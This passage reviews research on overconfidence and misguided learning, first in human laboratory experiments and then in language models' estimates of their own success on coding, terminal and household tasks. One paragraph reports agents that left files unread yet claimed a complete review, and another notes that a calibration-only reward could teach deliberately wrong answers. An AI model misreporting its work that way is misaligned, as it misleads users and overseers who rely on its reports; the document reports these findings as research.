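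Each man played six rounds with different numbers. In three of them, the payoff on the screen reflected his latest guess. In the other three, which served as a control, the screen kept showing a payoff based on his first guess. He could still act on a false belief in these rounds, but he did not see the results. The next table gives the average distance of each guess above or below the hidden number, relative to the first guess.

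| | Second guess | Third guess | Fourth guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, new feedback | −3.68 | −4.25 | −4.52 |
| Overconfident, control | −3.35 | −2.96 | −2.99 |
| Underconfident, new feedback | 2.79 | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Underconfident, control | 3.49 | 3.08 | 3.20 |

More than 80% of the overconfident men's final error was already present at their second guess, because they blamed the hidden number for one disappointing payoff before they had acted on any false belief. Self-defeating learning refers to the drift after that guess. Between the second and fourth guesses, these men's guesses moved 0.84 further from the truth when they received new feedback and 0.36 closer when they did not. The difference of 1.19 is 67% of what the model predicts.

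This is good evidence for the mechanism. The overconfident men had lower IQ scores than the others and might have been worse at the task, but the same men played under both conditions. New feedback led the underconfident men to correct more than half of their initial error, as the theory also predicts. The 13 men who knew their rank showed no drift.

The overconfident men's errors were about 40% smaller than the model predicts. The model puts the average belief close to its long-run value by the fourth guess, so too little time does not explain the difference. Götte and Kozakiewicz attribute it to the men learning about their own rank. When they measured beliefs about rank again at the end, the overconfident men's average overestimate had fallen from 29 percentile points to 17. The share of all participants with an accurate view of their rank had risen from 7.6% to 25%. Even so, almost 80%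 of the men who began overconfident were still overconfident after 24 guesses.

### Investing over a thousand periods

Özyılmaz (2023), in *Mental Models and Endogenous Learning*, gave participants far more feedback. He recruited 128 people through a laboratory at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They solved ten puzzles presented as an IQ test and stated how likely they were to fall in each fifth of a group of 20. He classified people as overconfident only if they gave zero probability to their true fifth and every lower one. This strict definition matches the theory's assumption of certainty, and 42 people met it.

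Each participant then managed an investment project of unknown quality. The expected profit was

(*a* + *e*)φ − *e*²/2,

the same function as in the earlier example of how hard to work. Here *a* is a score from 20 to 100 based on the person's rank, *e* is the amount invested and φ is the quality of the project, both between 0 and 100. The best investment equals φ. Feedback told participants only whether profit had beaten expectations, which was more likely when profit was higher. They made 28 decisions. The first ten each applied to one period, the next nine to ten periods each and the last nine to 100 periods each, which makes 1,000 periods in total.

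Özyılmaz removed most sources of error other than participants' misjudging their own rank. An on-screen report gave the correct estimate of the project's quality for each rank the participant might have, and a calculator worked out the best investment from the participant's beliefs about their rank.

Overconfident participants began by investing slightly, but not significantly, too much. Over the last 400 periods, they invested about 10 points less than the other participants, relative to the best amount for their projects. The others stayed close to the best amount throughout. At the last decision, the overconfident group's average shortfall was about 11 points, or 65% of what a simulation of the theory predicted.

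He also tested whether acting on false beliefs makes them worse. Half the participants received feedback on the investments they chose, and the other half on a fixed investment of 100, regardless of their choice. Heidhues and colleagues' theory predicts larger errors in the first group, but by the end, overconfident people's errors did not differ significantly between the two groups.

This result is weaker evidence against self-defeating learning than it may seem. Consider someone with a rank score of 40 who is sure that it is 60, and whose project has a quality of 53. The theory predicts that they will eventually invest 46 with the fixed feedback and 43 with their own, a difference of 3 points. If they are sure that their score is 80, it predicts 41 and 34, a difference of 7 points. With 42 people split between two groups, the estimated difference had a standard error of 4.7 points, so the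 experiment could easily have missed effects of this size.

By the end, 22% of the overconfident participants gave some probability to their true rank, which a learner following Bayes' rule could never do after ruling it out completely. But 13% of those who had initially allowed for their true rank ended up excluding it, so some of these changes may be careless answers. On average, overconfident participants lowered their estimates of their own rank score by more than Bayes' rule would justify. The reduction seemed larger among those who saw the results of their own investments, but the difference was not significant. Özyılmaz suggests this may be why their investments were no worse.

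### Whether false conclusions change effort

A person who works less after a disappointing result may have lost faith in their surroundings or in themselves. Drobner and Orhun (2023) designed an experiment that separates these causes in *The Dark Side of Overconfidence*, a plan they registered before collecting data. Participants solved 12 logic puzzles, learned their score and estimated their chance of ranking in the top half of a group of four. Two evaluators then each paid them $2 or nothing, one based on whether they ranked in the top half and the other based on a coin toss. Participants did not know which evaluator was which.

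Only people who received $2 from one evaluator and nothing from the other continued. This mixed feedback gives no information about rank, because it occurs whenever the coin flip doesn't match the person's rank, which happens half the time for strong and weak performers alike. But it does affect what people should believe about the evaluators. A participant who believes she has a 70% chance of being in the top half, and gets nothing from the first evaluator, should conclude that there is only a 30% chance that this evaluator rewards performance. If her true chance of being in the top half is 50%, the correct figure is also 50%.

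In the second stage, participants could decode up to 25 short texts and stop whenever they liked. The first evaluator paid $0.10 per text only if he was the one who rewarded performance. Overconfident participants whom he had paid earlier should therefore work too long, because they would be too sure that he rewards performance, while those he had not paid should stop too early. To vary confidence, Drobner and Orhun gave a randomly chosen half of the participants easier versions of the last five puzzles. In a trial run, participants with the easier version estimated their chance of reaching the top half at 65% on average, compared with 53% for those with the harder one.

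*Misguided Effort* (2025) describes an experiment conducted in December 2023 with 2,011 Americans. It reports that both overconfident and underconfident people drew false conclusions about the return to effort and then chose the wrong amount of effort. *The Evolution and Economic Consequences of Overconfidence* (Drobner, 2025) reports that overconfident people with poor initial results decided that effort had a low return and did less, while underconfident people made the opposite mistake.

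This is the clearest evidence that a false conclusion about their surroundings changes how hard people work, and it is much stronger evidence than the 14-second difference found by Marray and colleagues. However, the experiment covers only one round of inference. Participants received no new results to misread in the second stage, so it does not show that errors grow with repetition.

Other experiments have found that overconfident people work more. In *Overconfidence, Effort, and Investment*, Pikulina, Renneboog and Tobler (2014) studied students and financial professionals, and found that strong overconfidence led to too much effort and investment, moderate overconfidence led to accurate decisions, and underconfidence led to too little of both. Bruhin and colleagues also found that confidence raised effort in the team experiment described earlier. These results concern the direct effect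 of confidence on effort, which can be opposite to the indirect effect studied in the experiments on misguided learning, where confidence changes effort through what people infer about their surroundings.

### How much the errors cost

In the two experiments that allow a comparison, overconfident people's errors were roughly 60% to 65% as large as the theory predicts. The theory is about right on the direction of the errors but overstates their size, mainly because it assumes that people don't revise their opinions of themselves.

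The errors cost little. In Götte and Kozakiewicz's game, a guess off by 4.5 reduces the payoff by 1.7, or about 6% of what a typical overconfident participant earned. In Özyılmaz's experiment, a person with a rank score of 40 who invests 11 points too little in a project of quality 53 loses less than 2% of their profit. Marray and colleagues conclude from their own small estimates that programmes to correct people's views of their abilities might not be worth the expense.

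That conclusion depends on the tasks. The most striking losses in Heidhues and colleagues' model occur when a wrong action is nearly as harmful as the model allows, with *k* close to 1. None of these experiments varied how harmful a wrong action was, so they did not test the model's prediction that more harmful mistakes lead to worse beliefs. Participants also received unusual help, such as payoff tables and a calculator. This made the effect easier to measure, but the constant display of other possible ranks may have encouraged people to question their own.

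### Blame and self-esteem

The theory needs only a fixed belief, and experiments can show whether self-esteem is what keeps it fixed.

In *What to Blame?*, Coutts, Gerhards and Murad (2024) gave people feedback that depended on both their own ability and a teammate's. Participants revised their beliefs about themselves too favourably. To account for the feedback, they would then have had to think less of their teammates, but they did not. Marray and colleagues describe an earlier version of the study as finding that participants were too generous to both themselves and their teammates. When Coutts and colleagues replaced the teammate with a random factor, the bias disappeared.

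These findings count against the idea that people protect their self-image by blaming whatever else is available. They count less against the theory of misguided learning, in which an overconfident person underrates a random factor even when revising beliefs without bias. The results with teammates are harder to reconcile with that theory. If people can overrate themselves and their teammates at the same time, they are not making their beliefs fit their results, and the pessimism that drives self-defeating learning may never develop.

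In the press release *New study shows how we distort our beliefs about others for convenience* (2024), the researchers recommend that organisations reshuffle teams from time to time so that employees can learn their true strengths and weaknesses. The recommendation is similar to Hestermann and Le Yaouanq's result that changing surroundings can correct overconfidence. Murad adds that overconfidence seems to be less of a problem when people work with a robot or an AI tool.

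People do sometimes blame impersonal causes for their failures. In *Blaming Luck, Claiming Skill*, participants performed a task involving vision and movement and judged whether skill or chance determined their rewards. They credited successes to their own ability and failures to chance, and these judgments influenced their later decisions. In computer models of their behaviour, the bias came partly from a distorted view of their own ability, as in the theory of misguided learning, and partly from a separate tendency to interpret results favourably.

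Studies disagree on whether people generally give good news about themselves more weight than bad news. Of nine economic studies listed by Drobner, two found that they do, two found the opposite and five found no difference. Drobner proposes that the answer depends on the circumstances, and tested this in two experiments on IQ test results. In one, with 200 participants, people favoured good news if they expected never to learn their true rank, but weighed good and bad news more evenly if they expected to learn it by the end of the session. In the other, by Drobner and Goerg with 419 participants, people favoured good news after reading an article about how well intelligence tests predict success, but not after reading one that questioned the tests. People who received bad news also tended to decide that the tests mattered less. If Drobner's proposal is right, overconfidence should last longest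 when the ability matters to people and they don't expect to learn the truth soon.

Götte and Kozakiewicz directly measured the role of self-esteem in misguided learning. In 2018, a year after their main experiment, they repeated it with 155 men whose payoffs depended on another man's rank. Each participant's partner had taken the same IQ test and stated similar beliefs about his own rank. Participants estimated their partner's rank before and after the guessing game, and 73 overrated it before the game.

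These men also drew false conclusions about the hidden number, but their errors were smaller. Men who overrated themselves ended 1.14 further from the number than men who overrated their partners, and between 1.2 and 1.7 further after adjusting for differences between the groups. The pattern was reversed for underrating, with men who underrated themselves 0.85 closer to the number at the second guess than men who underrated their partners.

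The participants' final beliefs about rank suggest why:

| Share whose view of the rank became accurate | Own rank | Partner's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Began by overrating it | 18% | 27% |
| Began by underrating it | 30% | 18% |

People learned more readily that they were better than they had thought than that they were worse. This preference disappeared when they were learning about a stranger's rank. The difference in the first row is significant, at the 5% or 10% level, only after adjusting for participants' IQ results and initial errors.

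Men who overrated themselves ended at least 4.5 away from the hidden number on average. The extra 1.14 is therefore at most about a quarter of their error, and the largest adjusted estimate, 1.7, is at most 38%. The comparison may understate the role of self-esteem, because admitting that a partner had overrated himself might have made a participant wonder whether he had done the same. Even so, most of the misguided learning in this experiment probably happened because people reasoned from a wrong belief, which they also did when the belief was about someone else.

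## How well language models predict their own success

The theory of misguided learning applies to language models only if they overestimate their ability. Researchers test this by comparing models' self-estimates with their results. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) began this line of work by having models predict which questions they would answer correctly.

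### Confidence in an answer and confidence in a job

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, extended this idea from answering questions to carrying out tasks. A model can name the capital of France by recalling a fact, but to fix a bug it must edit files, run commands and respond to the results. If it estimates its chance of success at the start, it has to account for a long series of its own future actions.

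Recent models overestimate the accuracy of their answers by varying amounts. In a test of question-answering agents, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was less overconfident, with average confidence about 2 points above its accuracy in the ordinary condition and about 8 points above when the evidence was buried. On medical questions, *Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol's stated probabilities exceeded its accuracy by 8 to 16 points, depending on the benchmark.

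A model that accurately judges whether its answers are correct may still misjudge its chances of completing a task. It can examine an answer it has already written, but before it starts a task, it has only a description to go on.

### Estimates made before a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems that a model can solve in a single step. For each task, the model first estimated its chance of solving it in one attempt, then wrote a solution in response to a separate prompt. The prompt for the estimate included a warning that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake, but every model overestimated its success rate.

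Most models predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to be better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, as measured by AUROC, although most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend, so more capable models are not reliably better at predicting their own success.

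Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning in this experiment so that a model could not solve the problem in its hidden reasoning before estimating its chance of success. The results therefore do not show how well reasoning models predict their success in normal use.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested three models on multi-step tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal, such as configuring a server or repairing a code repository. The models were GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, with 9 billion each. Each model estimated its chance of success five times from the task description alone, and the researchers averaged the estimates. They then measured its success rate over as many as 32 attempts at each task, so that luck in a single run had little effect.

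| | Success, TBLite | Gap, TBLite | Success, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Gap, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

Task difficulty is unlikely to fully explain the models' overconfidence, although Moore and Healy's quizzes showed that difficult tasks can make even a sensible forecaster look overconfident. GLM-5.2 solved nearly three-quarters of the TBLite tasks and still overestimated its success rate. The models' estimates were also lower on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which was harder. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate was about 20 points lower there than on TBLite, and its average estimate was about 17 points lower.

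Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks. Its success rate on TBLite was 13 percentage points higher than Qwen3.5-9B's, while its average estimate of its own success was only about 3 points lower. Most of the reduction in its overconfidence gap therefore came from solving more tasks.

On one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated their chance of success at 88%. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Qwen3.5-9B, the smaller model, may have judged how easy the task looked without allowing for its own limitations. It did not always overlook them, since on another task it estimated its chance at 18% and succeeded in one of 32 attempts.

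The gap between predicted and actual success was even larger in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving in one or two focused sessions. They excluded eight that already had solutions and five without a clear true-or-false statement. The model then worked on the other 87 for almost three weeks. Its average estimated chance of success was 61.7%, and it solved nine (10.3%) with computer-checked proofs.

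This model picked its own problems, unlike the people who took Moore and Healy's quizzes. If its estimates had been accurate, it would have solved about 60% of the problems it rated at 60%, no matter how it chose them. It also had more time than its forecasts assumed, which should have helped it solve more of them.

Its estimates were still useful for choosing between problems. It solved four of the 17 that it rated at 75% or higher, and five of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.71, though nine successes are too few to measure this precisely. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351. The model would have scored 0.25 by stating 50% every time, and 0.093 by stating its true success rate of 10.3%.

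### Estimates made during a task

Barkan and colleagues expected an agent's estimates of its own success to improve as it worked, because it learns how difficult the task is and how well the work is going. They gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the older coding benchmark whose faulty tests OpenAI examined. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. It estimated its chance of success after every call and again after submitting its work. The researchers told the models that they were assessing the accuracy of these estimates, not the number of tasks solved.

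All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model on these tasks, became substantially less so. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their discrimination. But they also slowly gained confidence on tasks they went on to fail, and their discrimination fell below its starting level. Several recovered when they reflected on their submitted work. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others.

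Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell instead. They tested three models on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A fresh agent, built on the same model as the working agent, made each estimate. Before the work began, the estimating agent could read the repository but not run code. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the total steps, it read the record of the run so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch, either normally or with instructions to look for bugs.

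| Average estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| 25% of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| 50% of the way through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| 75% of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

By the last of the three checks during the work, Claude Opus 4.5 was underconfident by 10 points. The falling estimates brought the averages closer to the actual success rates, but for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude they did little to identify the runs that would fail. Claude's estimates fell by an average of 46 points in runs that succeeded and 38 in runs that failed, so stopping its runs when confidence dropped would have ended some that were going to succeed. Only Gemini 3 Pro improved at telling the two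 apart, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 at the first check to 0.64 at the last.

The opposite trends are likely due in part to who made the estimates. Barkan and colleagues' models judged their own work in progress, with their earlier estimates still in the conversation. Kaddour and colleagues used a second agent that had done none of the work. It was instructed to consider whether the first agent had found the root cause and whether the first agent showed signs of confusion, which made it more likely to notice trouble.

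The second agent also saw unfinished work. For the same runs, Claude's average estimate of success rose from 17% near the end of a run to 61% when a new reviewer saw the completed patch. A partial record contains wrong turns and remaining work, while a finished patch can look clean even if it is wrong.

The studies also used different benchmarks and models. SWE-bench Pro is harder than SWE-bench Verified, requiring changes that average 107 lines across about four files, so agents probably struggled more visibly on it. Barkan and colleagues found rising overconfidence in Sonnet models, while the other study used Opus 4.5 as its Claude model. To separate these explanations, a study would need to have the working agent and a fresh agent estimate the chance of success at the same points in the same runs, which neither group tried.

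An experiment with newer models suggests that an agent's forecasts can also fall while it works. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 100 household tasks in a simulator. In about half of the runs, they made some actions go wrong without an error message, for example by making the agent drop an object. At each step, the agent reported which of the task's requirements it had met, which it expected to meet by the end, and how confident it was that each report was exactly right.

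The agents began by predicting almost complete success. They lowered their forecasts as they worked, but these were generally still too high at the end. Their estimates of current progress, however, became less accurate, and late in the runs exceeded actual progress by 10.6 to 22.0 points. The agents were more confident in their forecasts after the task than before it, even though the forecasts had become less optimistic. A study's trend in "confidence" therefore depends partly on whether it measures how much success an agent predicts or how sure the agent is of that prediction.

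The experiment also suggests how confidence can grow without good reason. Agents often reported progress when nothing relevant had changed. In one run, an agent that was supposed to eat bread ate an aubergine instead and reported progress with 96% confidence. After such false reports, agents that kept the same forecast became more confident in it on average, though the increase was smaller than after real progress. The Sonnet models' rising confidence on tasks they failed may have a similar cause, if each edit looked like progress whether or not it brought them closer to a solution. Barkan and colleagues did not test this.

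An agent may also tell easy tasks from hard ones without knowing whether its current attempt is going well. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measured these abilities separately in agents built on two older Qwen models, which played a text-based game of household tasks. In the first few steps, the agents' confidence distinguished between tasks with an AUROC of about 0.83 for both models. Between attempts at the same task, the AUROC was 0.61 for the smaller model and 0.46 for the larger one, which is no better than guessing. Across all steps of the attempts, both figures were about 0.65, but counting the steps taken so far and treating more steps as a lower chance of success did better.

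*Last Step Matters* (2026) likewise concludes that early uncertainty cannot predict failure in agents doing long web-research tasks. These agents often abandon one line of search for another, so doubts about the first line may have little to do with the final answer.

### Estimates made after a task

After seeing the finished patches, Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers predicted that 73%, 77% and 61% would succeed, but the actual rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. Some of the "failed" patches may have been correct, since OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. Under the extreme assumption that the tests wrongly rejected a correct patch on 30 of the 100 tasks, the true success rates would have been 65%, 52% and 57%. The reviewers would still have been overconfident, though Claude only slightly. Weak tests that accept wrong patches would have the opposite effect, making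 the true success rates lower than the measured ones.

Seeing the patch did not help the reviewers pick out the failures. Their AUROC was lower than that of the estimates made before any work had begun: 0.58 versus 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.51 versus 0.53 for Gemini, and 0.55 versus 0.64 for Claude. With 100 tasks, these differences are well within the range of chance, though all three are in the same direction. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from what makes the task difficult. In one task about a web browser's dark mode, the agent that had seen only the task gave a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on knowing an exact setting name. The agent that saw the patch found its logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

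Instructions to look for bugs reduced the average estimates by 12 to 15 percentage points. They can also change what a reviewer notices. One patch that failed was supposed to add a new identifier to a library catalogue's search results. The ordinary reviewer thought the one-line change looked consistent with the surrounding code and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs found that another function would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

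Lowering every estimate by the same amount reduces the average but leaves the ranking of patches unchanged. To get better at telling good patches from bad ones, the reviewer has to lower its estimates more for the bad ones.

| | Drop for patches that passed | Drop for patches that failed | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
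| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

When told to look for bugs, GPT-5.2-Codex became more pessimistic about good and bad patches alike. Kaddour and colleagues calibrated this model better by statistically adjusting its ordinary estimates, which reduced its calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 under the bug-finding instructions. Gemini and Claude seem to have found real faults, but the differences between how far their estimates fell for good and bad patches were not statistically significant. Looking for bugs also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

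The reviewers' optimism does not seem to come from favouring their own model's work. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, both reviewers rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches higher than Gemini's. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. GPT's patches also passed more often in the main experiment.

Newer models can overrate or underrate their finished work. In preliminary experiments for *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents had to rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code, then estimate their own scores out of 100. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 points. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated consistently, sometimes giving itself a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points.

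Opus 5's modest self-assessments may be due more to its high scores than to better self-knowledge. It averaged 96.8%, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 82.0%. Like the people who took Moore and Healy's easy quizzes, Opus 5 had little room to overestimate. On one hard task, rebuilding the PHP programming language, both models estimated their scores at about 70, but the actual scores were 7 and 14.5.

### Whether a stated probability guides behaviour

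In the theory of misguided learning, an agent acts on its belief about its ability. A language model's stated probability of success might instead be a phrase that usually follows a question about confidence, with no connection to what the model does next.

In a separate experiment on paid contracts, Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions to accept or decline nearly always followed a consistent cut-off in their stated chance of success. This is good evidence that the estimates and decisions agree, but each model wrote both in the same reply, with the estimate first, so it might have chosen the decision to match the estimate.

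Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether confidence affects a model's behavior by changing its internal activity. They gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. By comparing the model's internal activity when it was more and less confident, they found a pattern associated with confidence. The model abstained less when they strengthened this pattern and more when they weakened it. In all four models they studied, the confidence a model stated in a separate exchange also helped predict when it would abstain, even after they accounted for the probability it assigned to its chosen answer.

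A model's stated confidence may reflect its commitment to an answer more than the likelihood that the answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and rated their confidence before learning that they could withdraw the answer. In four models without reasoning, the AUROC of stated confidence was typically 0.13 to 0.20 higher for predicting whether the model would keep its answer than for predicting whether the answer was correct. The probability that the model assigned to its chosen answer showed almost no such difference, and it predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. In four reasoning models, stated confidence was also more closely tied to the later decision than to correctness.

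A model's stated probability can therefore be inaccurate and still affect its decisions, as the theory requires of an overconfident belief. But these experiments used single questions, and an agent's decisions during a long job may depend on other things.

Models also fail to act on their stated doubts when the stakes change. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered models one point for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose. On a set of very hard academic questions, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67%. At penalties of 10 or more, its decisions to answer or abstain matched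 the best choice given its stated confidence only 26% of the time.

The two sets of results are compatible if models can apply a confidence cut-off but do not work out where it should be. Kumaran and colleagues found that models used their confidence to decide when to abstain if the instructions specified the cut-off. Wang and colleagues' models had to derive it from the penalty. Their scores improved substantially when the researchers worked out the cut-off and applied it to the models' stated confidence. This explanation is tentative because the studies mostly used different models.

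Other evidence suggests that models contain better information about their chances of success than they report. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted agents' success on command-line, database and Python tasks more accurately from the models' internal activity than from the text the agents produced. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, even though their internal signals separated right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence did. The percentages such models give therefore reflect how they answer the question more than what they know. But the models may not use this internal information, even if an outside observer can extract it.

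A model can also misreport the work it has done, which has little to do with estimating probabilities. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), twelve models had to review a set of files. The agent did not read every file in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those, its final message claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files. An agent that exaggerates what it did may also exaggerate its chance of success. A high estimate after a task is therefore weaker evidence of a mistaken belief than a decision that relies on the estimate and hurts the agent's results.

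### How training can inflate or correct confidence

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, typically with one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. A model with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". As *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out, this encourages models to guess when uncertain. The reward also ignores stated confidence, so a wrong answer given with certainty scores the same as one given with doubt.

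*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems made it more accurate but also more confident on average, including when it was wrong. A measure of its overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reviews earlier studies which found that training on people's preferences between answers can also make stated confidence less accurate. These findings do not prove that training caused the coding agents' overconfidence, since their developers used many kinds of training at once.

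Changing the reward can correct the problem. One method asks the model for both an answer and a probability *q*, awards one point if the answer is correct, and subtracts the squared difference between *q* and the outcome. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is

*p* − [(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The model's expected reward is highest when it states *q* = *p*, and this maximum increases with *p*. The reward therefore encourages both honest estimates and better answers.

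Without the point for a correct answer, training could teach a model to give deliberately wrong answers and state a 0% chance of being right, because it would receive no penalty for doing so. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) warns that rewarding calibration alone may reduce accuracy, and sets out conditions under which a reward encourages both.

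A model that almost always states high confidence is also difficult to train this way, because it rarely produces the lower numbers that the reward would favour. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes an extra training stage beforehand, in which the model samples its own answers and learns to state confidence levels based on them. This gives it a wider range of numbers to try, and it improved both calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks.

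Developers can also adjust a model's confidence estimates afterwards, without changing the model. Yang and colleagues fitted a simple correction for each model and type of report in the household tasks, using some tasks to set the correction and others to test it. Calibration error fell in every case, but the correction cannot improve a model's ranking of its own reports. Gemini 3.8 Flash's confidence barely distinguished its correct reports about the effect of each action from its incorrect ones (AUROC 0.53). The correction gave all of these reports nearly the same confidence, close to the model's average accuracy. This reduced the calibration error to 0.03% but left the confidence estimates almost useless for deciding which reports to check.

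## What language models learn from their own successes and failures

Developers can correct a model's self-estimates through training or a statistical adjustment, but an agent at work usually has to learn from its results as they arrive. Its weights, the numbers set in training, stay the same, so it can learn only from the text it reads before each task, which includes earlier tasks and their outcomes.

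### Nine job offers

In their experiment on paid contracts, Barkan and colleagues gave each model nine job offers in a row, each for a Python task from BigCodeBench. The model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code, earning $1 if the code passed every test and losing $1 if it didn't. It then learned the outcome and its total profit. If it declined, it never found out whether it would have succeeded. All earlier offers, decisions, code and outcomes stayed in the conversation.

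The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. They drew on 271 tasks that every model had solved in earlier tests and 193 that every model had failed. Each sequence had nine tasks, and the experiment used one sequence for each of the 512 (2⁹) possible patterns of solvable and unsolvable tasks. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, received slightly altered sequences. A model that accepted every offer or declined every offer would break even on average. A model that always knew which tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per offer.

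GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 responded very differently to this experience:

| Over the nine offers | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average self-estimate | Almost unchanged | Fell somewhat, but stayed far too high |
| Share of offers accepted | Almost unchanged | Fell to about half by the fifth offer |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | Improved slightly | Did not improve |
| Average profit per offer | Stayed near zero | Rose |

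The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable. More capable models tended to learn more, with exceptions such as Claude Opus 4, which did worse than every Sonnet model. Discrimination improved slightly in most models but worsened in several smaller ones. At the ninth offer, every model's average self-estimate was still above 50%.

An estimate above 50% at that point can be reasonable. Suppose a model starts with an estimate of 80%, based on experience equivalent to ten tasks, and then succeeds at four tasks out of eight. Its new estimate should be 12 out of 18, or 67%. A model whose estimate fell only from 80% to 79% after the same results would be treating its earlier estimate as if it rested on 232 tasks. GPT-4.1's nearly constant estimates are therefore much harder to defend than Sonnet 3.5's modest reduction.

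### How caution raised profits

Sonnet 3.5 earned more without getting any better at telling which tasks it could do. As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose a model estimates its chance of success on every task as either 90% or 75%. It gives the higher estimate to 70% of the tasks it can solve and 40% of those it can't, so its AUROC is 0.65. It accepts any task it rates at 70% or more, so it accepts all of them and breaks even.

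Now suppose that its failures lead it to lower every estimate by 10 points. Its average estimate falls from 83% to 73%, which is still 23 points too high, and its AUROC is unchanged. But the jobs it rated at 75% fall to 65%, below its cut-off. It now accepts 55% of the offers and earns an average of 15 cents on each offer it receives. This small reduction in overconfidence changes its behaviour a lot because many of its estimates were just above the cut-off. The model could already rank the jobs to some extent, and it profits from that ranking once it starts declining some of them.

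The models' decisions were reasonable given their stated chances of success. If a person's cut-off for taking a job is a stated chance *p*, meaning they are indifferent at that chance, then *p* times the value of gaining a dollar equals (1 − *p*) times the value of losing one. Someone who cares only about the average amount of money would have a cut-off of 50%. For someone with a cut-off of 70%, gaining a dollar matters only three-sevenths as much as losing one. Barkan and colleagues worked out each model's preferences this way and found that its decisions were consistent with always preferring more money. Every model's cut-offs implied risk aversion.

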